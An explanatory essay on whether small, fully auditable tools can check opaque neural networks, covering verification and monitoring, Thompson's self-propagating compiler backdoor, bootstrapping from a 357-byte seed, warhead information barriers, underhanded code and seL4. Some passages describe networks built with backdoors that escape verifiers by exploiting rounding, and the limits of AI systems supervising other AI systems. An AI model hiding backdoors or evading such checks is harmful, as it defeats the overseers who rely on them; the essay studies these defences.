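# Can simple, fully auditable tools verify opaque learned systems?

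## What would it mean for a simple tool to verify an opaque system?

An artificial neural network is a program in two parts. One part is ordinary code, often short, that multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. The other is a table of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote. A training procedure adjusted them repeatedly until the network's outputs fitted a body of examples. Most of what the network can do is encoded in the weights, which people cannot read the way they read code. In this sense, the network is an opaque learned system.

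People who rely on an opaque network want a way to check it, preferably with a tool that a competent person can read in full, so that they don't have to take the tool on faith. Whether such a simple tool can check the network depends a good deal on what "simple" and "check" mean.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each a number between 0 and 10. Its basic part, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, sometimes with a constant, which also counts as a weight here because training sets it too. The neuron then applies a simple function to the sum, commonly ReLU, or max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

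The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is *a* − *b*. The second has weights −1 and 1, so its sum is *b* − *a*. A last neuron adds the two results. If the inputs are 5 and 3, the sums are 2 and −2, ReLU turns them into 2 and 0, and the output is 2. The intermediate numbers, 2 and 0, are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training.

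A few more pairs show that this network computes the distance between its two inputs. A person can read its weights as instructions only because there are six of them and someone chose them to be readable.

### Where the opacity lies

The code stays short even for a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, trains and runs one in a single 200-line Python file with no outside libraries. The weighted sum takes two lines, and ReLU is again max(0, x). The weights start as random numbers near zero. The script takes a name from a long list, measures how badly the network predicted each next letter, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After doing this 1,000 times, it prints twenty invented names.

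Those 200 lines contain no spelling rules. Whatever the program has learned about names is in its weights, which number 4,192 according to Julio's *Demystifying AI*. In larger models, the weights outnumber the lines of code by far more. Karpathy's earlier project *nanoGPT* defines a model in about 300 lines and can load the weights of OpenAI's GPT-2, which number 124 million in the version the project reproduces. Openly published models have since passed a trillion weights. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active at a time, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. A person reading one weight a second would need about seventy minutes to get through microgpt and about 89,000 years to get through Kimi K3.

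The length is arguably a smaller problem than how little the reader would learn in those seventy minutes. The weights and architecture together determine what a network does on every possible input, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. But even a specialist who sees −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 would struggle to work out what sort of model they came from or what its makers trained it to do, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

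One cannot point to a stretch of a network's weights and name the job it does. *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n, gives two reasons. Training spreads even a simple concept over connections in different parts of the network, and a single neuron may represent several features at once.

How opaque weights are seems to depend on how people train them. In *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields*, Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025) partly challenge the traditional view of weights as opaque by-products of training. They worked with networks that each encode a single image or shape, and restricted the kind of change that training could make to a shared starting network. The resulting weights had a structure that reflected meaning. This is encouraging, but the weights are still far from being readable as a program.

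### What a check rests on

An auditable tool is one that a competent person can read and check in full, including whatever builds and runs it. That last requirement is hard to meet because even an easily read ten-line script runs on a far longer interpreter, where a fault can falsify the result. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the result of a check to hold: the tool's code, the compiler, the hardware and any assumptions about how they behave. Some programmers try to shrink it by building everything up from bootstrap programs small enough to inspect byte by byte. Code written for efficiency matters to an auditor because it is what actually runs, although Karpathy remarks of his 200 lines that "everything else is just efficiency".

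A check also needs a specification, an exact statement of the property it is meant to establish. For the distance network, the specification might be that whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output is at most 10. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form that most tools in the field use: for every input *x*, if a condition P(*x*) holds, then a condition Q(*f*(*x*)) holds, where *f* is the network.

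One example is ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. This network models an aircraft controller. It takes five measurements of another aircraft's position and movement and outputs one of five pieces of advice: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software specified nine properties the network should satisfy. One is that it never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

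A tool is sound if it never passes something that violates the specification. A sound tool may still reject a network that satisfies the specification, and a program that rejects everything is sound but useless.

### Testing, verification and monitoring

Suppose training has left the distance network with a third neuron. This neuron computes the sum *a* + *b* − 19 and applies ReLU, and the last neuron multiplies the result by 20. For nearly all inputs the sum is negative, so ReLU makes it zero and the network behaves as before. When both inputs are 10, however, the sum is 1 and the network outputs 20, although the true distance is 0 and the specification allows at most 10.

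Testing means running the network on some inputs and examining the outputs. Only about one in 760 pairs in the whole range breaks the specification, so a hundred tests drawn at random from that range would miss the fault almost nine times in ten.

Verification covers every input in a stated set, even when the set is infinite. For the original two-neuron network, the proof takes a few lines. The sums *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* are opposites, so at most one of the two activations is above zero, and neither can exceed 10. The output is therefore at most 10 for every pair in the range. This argument fails once the third neuron is added, and a verifier that searched for a counterexample could return the pair 10 and 10.

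Monitoring handles each input as it arrives, while the network is in use. One line of code that replaces any output above 10 with 10 will enforce the specification, and the person who writes it doesn't need to know anything about the neurons. But the specification only bounds the output and doesn't require it to be correct. When both inputs are 10, the monitor returns 10 where the right answer is 0, which satisfies the specification but is as wrong as the permitted range allows. For many real tasks, a better specification is hard to write.

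Verification has a weakness too, because its trusted base can include false assumptions. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers usually work on a converted copy of the network, and that the mainstream ones assume its arithmetic is exact. The running network uses floating-point numbers, which computers round, so *a* + (*b* + *c*) and (*a* + *b*) + *c* can give different results. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one group that devised a way to search for rounding errors that break a property already certified for the exact version, and another that built networks with backdoors that escape detection as long as the analysis ignores rounding.

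One possible response is to verify the real code, including its rounding. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, existing software verifiers struggle with the scale and complexity of neural network code. Automated testing currently does better, but they note that it cannot prove correctness.

### Small, intelligible, not learned

People who call a tool simple may mean that it is small, that a person can understand it, or that somebody wrote it by hand instead of training it. These properties are easy to confuse, but a tool can have any one of them without the other two.

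Once trained, microgpt could serve as a crude check on a database of names by flagging entries to which it assigns a low probability. It would be small enough that its weights would fit on about a dozen printed pages, but the weights would be learned, and a person reading them would not be able to interpret them.

A spam filter could learn one score for every word in a large dictionary and add up the scores of the words in a message. The filter would be large, with perhaps half a million scores, all set by training. It would still be intelligible, because anyone could look up how much a word counts towards the verdict, and the filter only adds these scores.

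The verifiers that specialists use on neural networks are an example of the remaining mismatch. They are written by people rather than learned, but Cordeiro and colleagues describe them as complex software, built for speed, that is itself often intractable to verify. An auditor who wants something readable gains little by replacing billions of weights with a large body of optimised code.

An auditable tool has to be both small and intelligible. Writing a tool by hand helps mainly because the result is more likely to be intelligible, but the verifiers show that hand-written tools can still be hard to understand.

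### What there is to check

A tool can take hold of a network at four different places.

- **One answer.** If a network outputs the claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a program that can multiply will confirm it. How the network found the factors is irrelevant.
- **Behaviour over many inputs.** The requirement on ACAS Xu is of this kind, as is the bound on the distance network. The checker needs the exact weights, because the claim extends to inputs that nobody has tried.
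- **The network's internals.** Someone who has understood the faulty distance network could raise an alarm whenever the third neuron's activation rises above zero. This needs the most knowledge, since a person must first find out what the activation means.
- **Its actions.** Where a network's output leads to something happening in the world, such as a command to delete a file, a program can stand in between and refuse every deletion outside one folder.

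Checks on single answers and on actions can work without examining the network's internals, which makes them attractive for very large models. But they establish nothing about what the network will produce next.

### The hope and the doubt

The hope is that people can use a small tool they can read to justify trusting a large system they can't. Research on neural network verification already does a modest version of this. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that because nobody can realistically verify the verifiers, some verifiers now produce a proof along with their verdict. A separate and relatively simple program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof, so a person needs to verify only the proof checker. If it accepts the proof, the network has the stated property, even if the verifier was badly written. This still depends on the specification and the rest of the trusted base, but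 no longer on the correctness of the large, complicated verifier.

The doubt is that a tool cannot check how well a network does its task if the tool is too simple to represent what the network does. Cordeiro and colleagues note that people usually turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs with their correct outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other. A short program that could check whether a car's vision network had missed a pedestrian would need some description of what a pedestrian looks like. If anyone could write that description in a few hundred lines of code, there would have been much less reason to train the network.

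This doubt seems right for some properties and wrong for others. A check has to represent the property, which may be far simpler than the task, just as checking a factorization by multiplying is easier than finding the factors. The requirement on ACAS Xu only rules out one plainly bad piece of advice, without specifying the best turn. A property can also be simple to state but impossible for a network to learn from data alone. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness, which requires that a small change to an input produce only a small change in the output. Somebody has to state this requirement because it covers inputs outside the training data. The formula takes one line, but in the standard format that verifiers read, the same statement for a network that classifies small images takes a couple of thousand lines, which makes it harder to audit. The doubt is strongest when the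 property is about as complex as the task itself, as it is for "this summary is faithful" or "this advice is good".

One way around this is to give up simplicity and use a more capable model to read the network. In a November 2026 post, Rikiya Takehi and his collaborators claimed that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, had worked out from another network's raw weights that the network played Pong, a basic video game. Willison then got one of the post's examples to work on his laptop with a model of 27 billion weights. The Hindustan Times notes that the networks Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also quotes Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher, who thinks the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing. Even if the method works on larger networks, the model reading them would still be an opaque learned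 system. An auditor would have no more reason to trust its verdict than to trust the network under examination, unless a small program could confirm that verdict.

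## How small can a trusted tool be made?

A small program that confirms a verdict depends on the compiler that turned it into machine code, and an earlier compiler built that compiler. Another tool could check all of them, but it would need checking too. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that this regress has no end. He says that each extra check only makes an error less likely, and that the last link is typically a single human being, whose mind nobody can currently verify. He concludes that complete certainty is impossible for proofs, software and AI.

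That rules out certainty but not very high confidence. Yampolskiy expects probabilistic checking to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and he says his argument is probably correct but not guaranteed to be.

The regress is more worrying when every checker is as opaque as the system it checks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims to prove that if AGIs (AI systems with very broad abilities) supervise other AGIs, each new level has the same gap as the level below, so the top level is always uncertified. This claim is about supervisors that are themselves AGIs, so it does not rule out ending the chain with something small enough for a person to read in full.

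### What a compiler can hide

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file of machine code that the computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed in three stages that reading a program's source code is not enough to know whether the program can be trusted.

Ken Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which the copy will also include.

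Next he showed that a compiler's binary can contain information that its source lacks. C programmers write a line break as `\n`. The C compiler is itself written in C, and the part that handles `\n` returns `\n`, so the character's numerical code appears nowhere in the source. To add the vertical tab, `\v`, a programmer has to write its code, 11, into the source and compile once. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new binary contains the number, and every compiler built with it will too.

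Thompson then sabotaged the compiler by adding two routines to its source. The first detected the source of the Unix login program and compiled it into a version that also accepted a password he knew. The second detected the compiler's own source and inserted both routines into the result. Once he had compiled the modified source and installed the binary, he could delete both routines from the source. Anyone reading the compiler's source would then find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the installed binary would produce a new binary that still contained both routines.

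Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you "did not totally create yourself". He demonstrated the attack in a compiler, but he thought it would also work in an assembler or even in a processor's microcode, its lowest layer of instructions, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

According to Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson used the attack successfully on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. He had also sabotaged their disassembler, the program that displays machine code in readable form. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, reports instead that someone noticed the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that version is right, the attack was discovered because of a bug in the sabotage, rather than by reading the source.

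### Starting from 357 bytes

Guix is a version of the GNU/Linux operating system whose developers want to build everything from source. To compile the first program, they needed a compiler, a shell and other tools that already existed as binaries. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* explains that these binaries came to about 250 MB and were nearly impossible to audit. GNU's *Stage0* compares that amount to 250,000 pages full of numbers.

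Guix first cut its bootstrap binaries to about 60 MiB. Its announcement, *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, then reported that more than 22,000 packages trace back to a 357-byte program.

That program is hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits (base 16, with A to F standing for 10 to 15) and writes the byte for each pair. It ignores comments, which are notes for human readers. For example, one line of its source begins with 58, followed by a comment that names the instruction and another that gives its purpose. When hex0 reads this line, it skips both comments and writes one byte with the value 88 (5 × 16 + 8). A reader can look up what that byte does in the processor's manual.

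The rest of the program works in similarly small steps. For instance, hex0 turns a typed digit into a number by subtracting 48 from the character's code. The character "7" has the code 55, and 55 − 48 is 7.

Hex0's own source is also in this format, so it corresponds to the binary byte for byte. Anyone can produce the binary by deleting the comments and converting each pair of hex digits to a byte. Guix's manual shows how to do this with standard text tools, and it could also be done by hand. An ordinary compiler performs many steps to turn source into a binary, and Thompson's sabotage depended on nobody inspecting them. Hex0's conversion leaves hardly anything to inspect, so Guix's developers feel justified in treating the 357-byte binary as source code.

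A person can compare every byte of hex0 with its source, which matters more than its ability to build itself. Thompson's sabotaged compiler could also reproduce itself, so that ability alone would prove little.

Each tool in the chain then makes the next one less tedious to write.

| Tool | Language of its source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | commented hex | Converts pairs of digits into bytes |
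| hex1 | hex0 | One-character labels, so programmers need not calculate the distance of every jump |
| hex2 | hex1 | Long labels and absolute addresses |
| M0 | hex2 | Named abbreviations, so programmers can write instructions instead of their hex codes |
| M2-Planet | C | Compiles a simple form of C |
| Mes | simple C | Runs programs in the language Scheme, including a fuller C compiler |

M0 only replaces each abbreviation in the text with its hex code, and hex2 turns the result into a binary. With these tools the builder can build a first C compiler, then a macro assembler, M1, and then M2-Planet. M2-Planet builds Mes, which has about 5,000 lines of C. Mes's C compiler builds a modified version of TinyCC, a small C compiler. The builder then compiles a series of old versions of GCC, the GNU compiler, ending with GCC 4.9.4.

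Zakaria extends this work in *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*, which describes a chain from the same seed to GCC 10 and clang 22, another widely used compiler. The resulting toolchain passed all 236 tests he ran from a published C++ library. Zakaria says that a large language model helped him write the later part of the build. This doesn't undermine the approach as long as somebody reads the model's contribution, which is human-readable source code.

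### Typing a program in by hand

Published figures for the size of the seed vary, mainly because programmers keep shrinking it. The stage0-posix project maintains the chain for ordinary operating systems, and its *Releases* records cuts to the x86 seed from 357 bytes to 256, then 190, then 181. The 64-bit version went from 405 bytes to 229. Projects that use the seed update at different times. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024), one developer says they still use the 357-byte version while others discuss the 190-byte one. The figures also include a header that the operating system needs to load the file, so the code itself is smaller.

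A seed of 181 bytes leaves less to check than one of 357, but it may not be easier to understand, because programmers often save bytes with tricks that make code harder to follow. The original project, stage0, sets a more useful standard for an auditor. It allows a seed of up to a kilobyte, but aims for 70% of programmers to be able to understand all the code. Even if it meets that goal, readers might not spot a fault.

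The first program still has to get onto a machine without software from another machine. The 268-byte stage0 monitor is for computers with no operating system or firmware (the built-in software that starts a computer). A person types commented hex, and the monitor stores the typed text on one tape and the corresponding bytes on another. The first program to type in is the hex0 assembler, which is 260 bytes long, or 520 hexadecimal digits. A basic text editor comes next, so the person can correct mistakes without starting over.

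The monitor also has to get onto the machine. According to stage0's notes, people may use any hex converter, in any language, on any system. The results must be identical to the last bit, so comparing the outputs of two converters would reveal anything that one of them had added.

Jeremiah Orians, who created hex0, wrote the code in assembly language first and then converted it to hex by hand, usually with about a dozen bugs along the way. He calls validating it by hand "insanely painful" and asks that someone with a completely different kind of computer repeat the conversion and compare the results.

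### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler took that kind of comparison much further with diverse double-compiling, a method that develops an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. It requires a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same sabotage as the first, but no one has to be able to read either compiler in full.

Suppose an auditor suspects a compiler binary, A, and has the source code that A supposedly came from. The auditor first checks that A reproduces itself when it compiles this source. The rest of the procedure doesn't run A.

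1. The auditor compiles the source with a different compiler, T. The result, X, will normally differ from A in its bytes, because T translates in its own way. But if the source is genuine, X and A do the same job.
2. The auditor uses X to compile the source again. X should translate exactly as A does, so the new binary, Y, should be identical to A.

If Y and A match bit for bit, the source accounts for everything in A. If they differ, either A has hidden content or one of the method's assumptions is false. Thompson's sabotage survives by copying itself whenever the compiler runs, but this method produces Y without running A.

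Wheeler calls T "trusted" even if it is slow, faulty or malicious, as long as nothing in it affects this particular result. A compiler from before A existed is a good choice, preferably from the original disks, because its makers would have had to sabotage a program nobody had written yet. Running T on another kind of processor makes a shared attack even less likely. The method also requires that T interpret the language as the source code requires, and that the compiler under test produce the same output every time.

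Wheeler first demonstrated diverse double-compiling on TinyCC, with GCC as the trusted compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including GCC and a small one containing malicious code.

Unlike building everything from a seed, double-compiling lets outsiders check a finished compiler without changing how its makers build it. The evidence is also different. It depends on two compilers being unlikely to share the same sabotage, and most people who use the method will never read T. But the two approaches can support each other. Wheeler points out that an auditor could write T from scratch, because it only has to compile one program and can be slow. A compiler built up from hex0 comes close to that.

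### A processor from the 1970s

Both methods deal with software and leave the processor alone. Arms control is one field where that isn't good enough.

If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector needs to confirm that the objects being dismantled are real warheads. Warheads emit gamma rays, and the number detected at each energy (the spectrum) depends on the materials and their arrangement. The spectrum is therefore good evidence, but it would also reveal design secrets. Since around 1990, researchers have worked on information barriers, devices that measure the radiation and display only a pass or a fail.

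The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device reveals nothing beyond the test result. The inspector must be sure that the host hasn't built in a hidden switch that turns on the "pass" light. A black box supplied by either side satisfies only that side. When Russian inspectors visiting the United States in the early 2000s were shown a green light, one remarked that it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

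Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip at high resolution, reconstructed its entire circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The prototype uses an Apple IIe running at 1 MHz with about 4,000 bytes of software, whereas their earlier prototype used an 866 MHz processor running Linux.

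The age of these chips also makes a backdoor less likely. They were made over forty years ago, so their makers would have had to plan it for an inspection device that didn't yet exist.

The device compares each object with a template, a spectrum recorded from an object that both sides accept as genuine. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 256 channels, and merges the channels into twelve broad bins. It then calculates

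χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

where *Mᵢ* is the measured count in bin *i*, *Tᵢ* is the template's count, and the sum runs over all twelve bins. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the measurement has 10,100, that bin adds 1 to the total. A difference of that size is ordinary chance, so a genuine object should score somewhere around a dozen if nothing else varies. If the measurement has 11,000 counts, the bin adds 100.

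In the tests, cobalt-60 sources stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same sources with a weak caesium-137 source added stood in for the false one. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of each, and the scores formed two clearly separate groups, one on each side of a threshold of 100. At the 2,000 counts a second they expect in a real inspection, a measurement takes two to three minutes.

The experiment is good evidence that such a primitive processor can do the task, but much weaker evidence about real warheads, which it didn't include. The threshold was also arbitrary. In practice, the two countries would have to negotiate it, because real warheads differ slightly in manufacture and age.

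### What people still have to trust

The 357-byte figure can make Guix's trusted base look smaller than it is. At the time of the announcement, a 25 MiB binary of Guile, a Scheme system, still controlled the first steps of the build. The binary was more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. Zakaria's build generates its own report of outside programs, which lists only the seed and a prebuilt shell.

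The kernel, the core of the operating system, is under these, followed by the firmware and then the processor. stage0-posix credits a related project, builder-hex0, with solving the kernel problem down to the firmware. The firmware is harder to remove than the kernel. *Finding the Bottom Turtle* points out that on an ordinary PC, hundreds of megabytes of firmware may run before the first instruction that an auditor has read, and some of it keeps control over the machine afterwards.

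Users also have to trust the source code. A perfect chain from hex0 would show that nobody hid anything between a compiler's source and its binary, but the source itself could still contain a backdoor in plain view. Wheeler says the same of double-compiling, which also relies on the trusted compiler T and on the machine that compares the files.

The main thing left to trust in the warhead device is that its chip really is an old 6502. A host could put a modern chip in the same casing. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy, or ways of confirming a chip's age and origin, but had not yet done so. The prototype also contains a commercial high-voltage module and a converter chip that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. Even with perfect electronics, the result depends on the template having come from a real warhead.

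These tools can be so small partly because the objects they check are simple. Two files either match or differ, and a radiation spectrum is reduced to twelve counts. A toolchain built from hex0 could help confirm that a neural network's weights match the published file byte for byte, and that the code running them matches its source. This would help guard against tampering, but the auditor would learn nothing about what those weights make the network do.

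## How reliably can people check a small program?

A person who reads a whole program may not notice what is wrong with it, but the case for small tools rests on the assumption that they will. Even the creator of hex0 made mistakes when he converted his own code by hand, and a stranger reading the result knows less about the code than he did.

### Planted defects

Researchers study code reviewers by planting defects in code and recording who finds them. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an online experiment in which participants review a change to five files. They are not told that two of the files contain one defect each. Some participants see one defective file first and the other last, and the rest see the reverse. If people miss a defect more often when its file comes last, their attention has probably flagged, since the code is the same.

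*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several earlier experiments. In one, 183 students each did five reviews, and turning the task into a game had no effect on quality. In another, reviewers who had a tool for tracing the effects of a change worked quickly and found more bugs, so reviewers without the tool were missing bugs that people could find.

These experiments only partly show how well an auditor would do. The participants had ordinary programs and limited time, whereas a specialist could spend a month on a few hundred bytes. But the specialist may face an author who wants the fault to go unnoticed.

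### Code written to deceive

Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write a C program that would pass a code review but secretly does harm, and the harm must look like an honest mistake if found. According to NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, earlier contests called for code that miscounted votes or skimmed money from financial transactions.

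The 2015 task closely resembled the job of the warhead device built around the 6502 processor. The Register (2016) reported that entrants had to write a function that compared a scan of a warhead with the readings expected from a real one, and returned 1 if they matched within a threshold. The function also had to hide a flaw that would let a country pass off fakes as real warheads. Linus Åkesson won with the entry he presents in *Faking Fissile Material*.

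An invented example gives an idea of how little code such a flaw needs. In C, a programmer might write one bin's share of the warhead device's score, (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*, like this:

`d = m[i] - t[i]; score += d * d / t[i];`

This matches the formula symbol for symbol. Suppose the variables are unsigned integers, which are whole numbers with no minus sign. The line gives sensible scores on a laptop. But the size of an ordinary integer in C depends on the compiler, and compilers for processors like the 6502 commonly use 16 bits. The largest possible number is then 65,535, and counting past it starts again from 0.

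If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the measurement has 12,560, the difference is 2,560 and its square is 6,553,600. That is exactly 100 times 65,536, so the processor stores 0. The bin should add 655 to the score, but it adds nothing. Since no stored square can exceed 65,535, a bin with 10,000 counts in the template can never add more than 7. Twelve such bins can't reach the threshold of 100, so the device would pass any object.

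A reader who spotted this flaw couldn't tell whether the programmer was dishonest or had forgotten about the processor. Testing the real device once with an obviously wrong object would expose the flaw, which is a good reason to test the device as well as read the program.

The contest shows that such deception is possible, but not how often it would work, because the organisers choose the cleverest entry and don't measure how many reviewers each one fools. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, noted at the time that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms control.

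### Six bytes that took decades

A very short program can be hard to understand even if nobody designed it to be. The clearest examples are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The machine looks at one square at a time and is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, an instruction tells it what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. This machine has two states, A and B:

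| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, stop |

The Turing machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros and stops after six steps, leaving four 1s. A reader can check this with a pencil in a minute.

In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states can take on such a tape and still stop. For two states the answer is six. For five states it is 47,176,870, which an online collaboration settled in 2024. This was the first new value determined in the series in more than 40 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

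A five-state machine has ten instructions. Each allows 24 choices (two symbols, two directions, and five states or a stop), so the whole machine fits in six bytes, a thirtieth of the length of the smallest bootstrap seed.

Running a machine shows whether it stops only if it does stop. After a billion steps, it might stop on the next one or continue forever. To show that it never stops, someone has to find a reason why it can't, and a person can know every instruction and follow every step without seeing that reason.

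Some larger machines run forever, but the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't prove it. One such machine works through every possible proof from those axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. It needs many more than five states, but it is still a modest program because the axioms and rules of logic are short. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops. But a proof of that from the axioms would also prove that they are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The axioms can't establish the busy beaver value for machines of that size either, because anyone who knew the value could prove that the machine runs forever by running it for that many steps and seeing that it hadn't stopped.

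Auditors usually have an easier task than busy beaver researchers, who have to deal with every possible machine, including ones with no practical use. The programmer who writes a useful program normally has a reason for thinking that each part works, and can write it down. Having those reasons as well as the code makes an auditor's job much easier.

### A proof in place of a reader

A formal proof gives reasons so exact that a program can check each step. One of the best-known examples is the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel. The kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof, including its libraries, took 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a system for writing and checking formal proofs. Trustworthy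 Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that a printed copy would be about half a metre thick.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that the proof took 23 lines and half a person-day for each line of code.

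The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one describes what the kernel does but not how. For example, when choosing which program thread runs next, the kernel may pick any thread that is ready, or idle. The second description adds the method of searching the queues in order of priority. The third is the C code, including its pointers and lists.

To link two descriptions, Klein and colleagues first defined when a state of the more detailed one matches a state of the more abstract one. They then proved that whenever two states match and the detailed version takes a step, the abstract version has a permitted step after which the states match again. The C code therefore never does anything the abstract description forbids, however long the kernel runs. The proof assumes nothing about how programs on the machine behave, so it covers malicious ones too. It also shows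 that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop.

All this depends on Klein and colleagues' assumption that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, processor cache management and hardware were correct. According to the blog microkerneldude, researchers later extended the guarantee from the C code to the finished binary, so users no longer have to trust the C compiler.

Users still have to trust the abstract description, and only a person can judge whether it describes the kernel they want. The description is 4,900 lines long, about a third the length of the C code when both are written in the same notation, so the proof leaves an auditor much less to read.

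Before verification began in earnest, student projects and work on moving the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification uncovered another 144. Most came from typos, misread specifications, or changes that the programmers had made in one place and forgotten in another. The people who found the first 16 were using the kernel rather than auditing it, so a careful reader would presumably have found more. Still, 90% of the known defects remained until the proof, and few were subtle. In a talk the same year, Heiser (2009), one of the kernel's developers, put the number of bugs in the design and the specification at about 150 each.

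A proof also makes software harder to change. When the developers added a faster way for programs to reply to each other, they changed less than 5% of the code, but this broke so many established properties that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### Where verified software still fails

If proofs work, the bugs that remain should be in places the proofs don't cover. Two studies went looking for them.

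*Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by generating random C programs. If the same valid program gives different results when built with two compilers, at least one of them must be wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

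One of those compilers was CompCert, most of which comes with a formal proof. The researchers found bugs only in the unproved parts. They found none in the middle of the compiler, where it transforms the program, although all the other compilers had bugs there. They spent about six CPU-years trying to make the early 2011 development version produce wrong code, and failed, according to a passage quoted on the seL4 project's website.

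In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system (quoted in a mailing-list post, Faria 2017). Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the proved protocols and found none.

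This is good evidence for formal proof, but it also shows its limits. Proved code receives data from outside, and the people who write the proof have to make assumptions about that source. If they assume the network can't deliver a message twice and it can, the proof is valid but doesn't apply to the running system. Specifications can fail in a similar way. According to lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a specification may guarantee too little or too much. For instance, it may leave open whether a request can take effect more than once.

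### When AI writes the proof

The main objection to formal proof used to be the cost. In December 2025, Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, and predicted that AI would make formal proof mainstream. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof checker checks the proofs it writes.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs that share memory. A single proof can take an expert days. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic, only the lemma statements and the surrounding code, and had it try again whenever Coq rejected an attempt. It proved all the lemmas in about 380 hours of model time. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the lemmas in other collections,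 most of which were easier.

The model could have seen the original proofs during training. Kan and colleagues reply that, except for trivial cases, its proofs differ from the published ones. They also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof system, and it proved them all. That makes simple copying unlikely, although the Coq library already contained proofs of much the same mathematics. In all these tests, people had already found the right statements to prove, which is a large part of the work.

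In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it, while he supervised without writing any code or proofs himself. One encryption module took about six hours of his time, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in time but stresses that this is a single comparison. Three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

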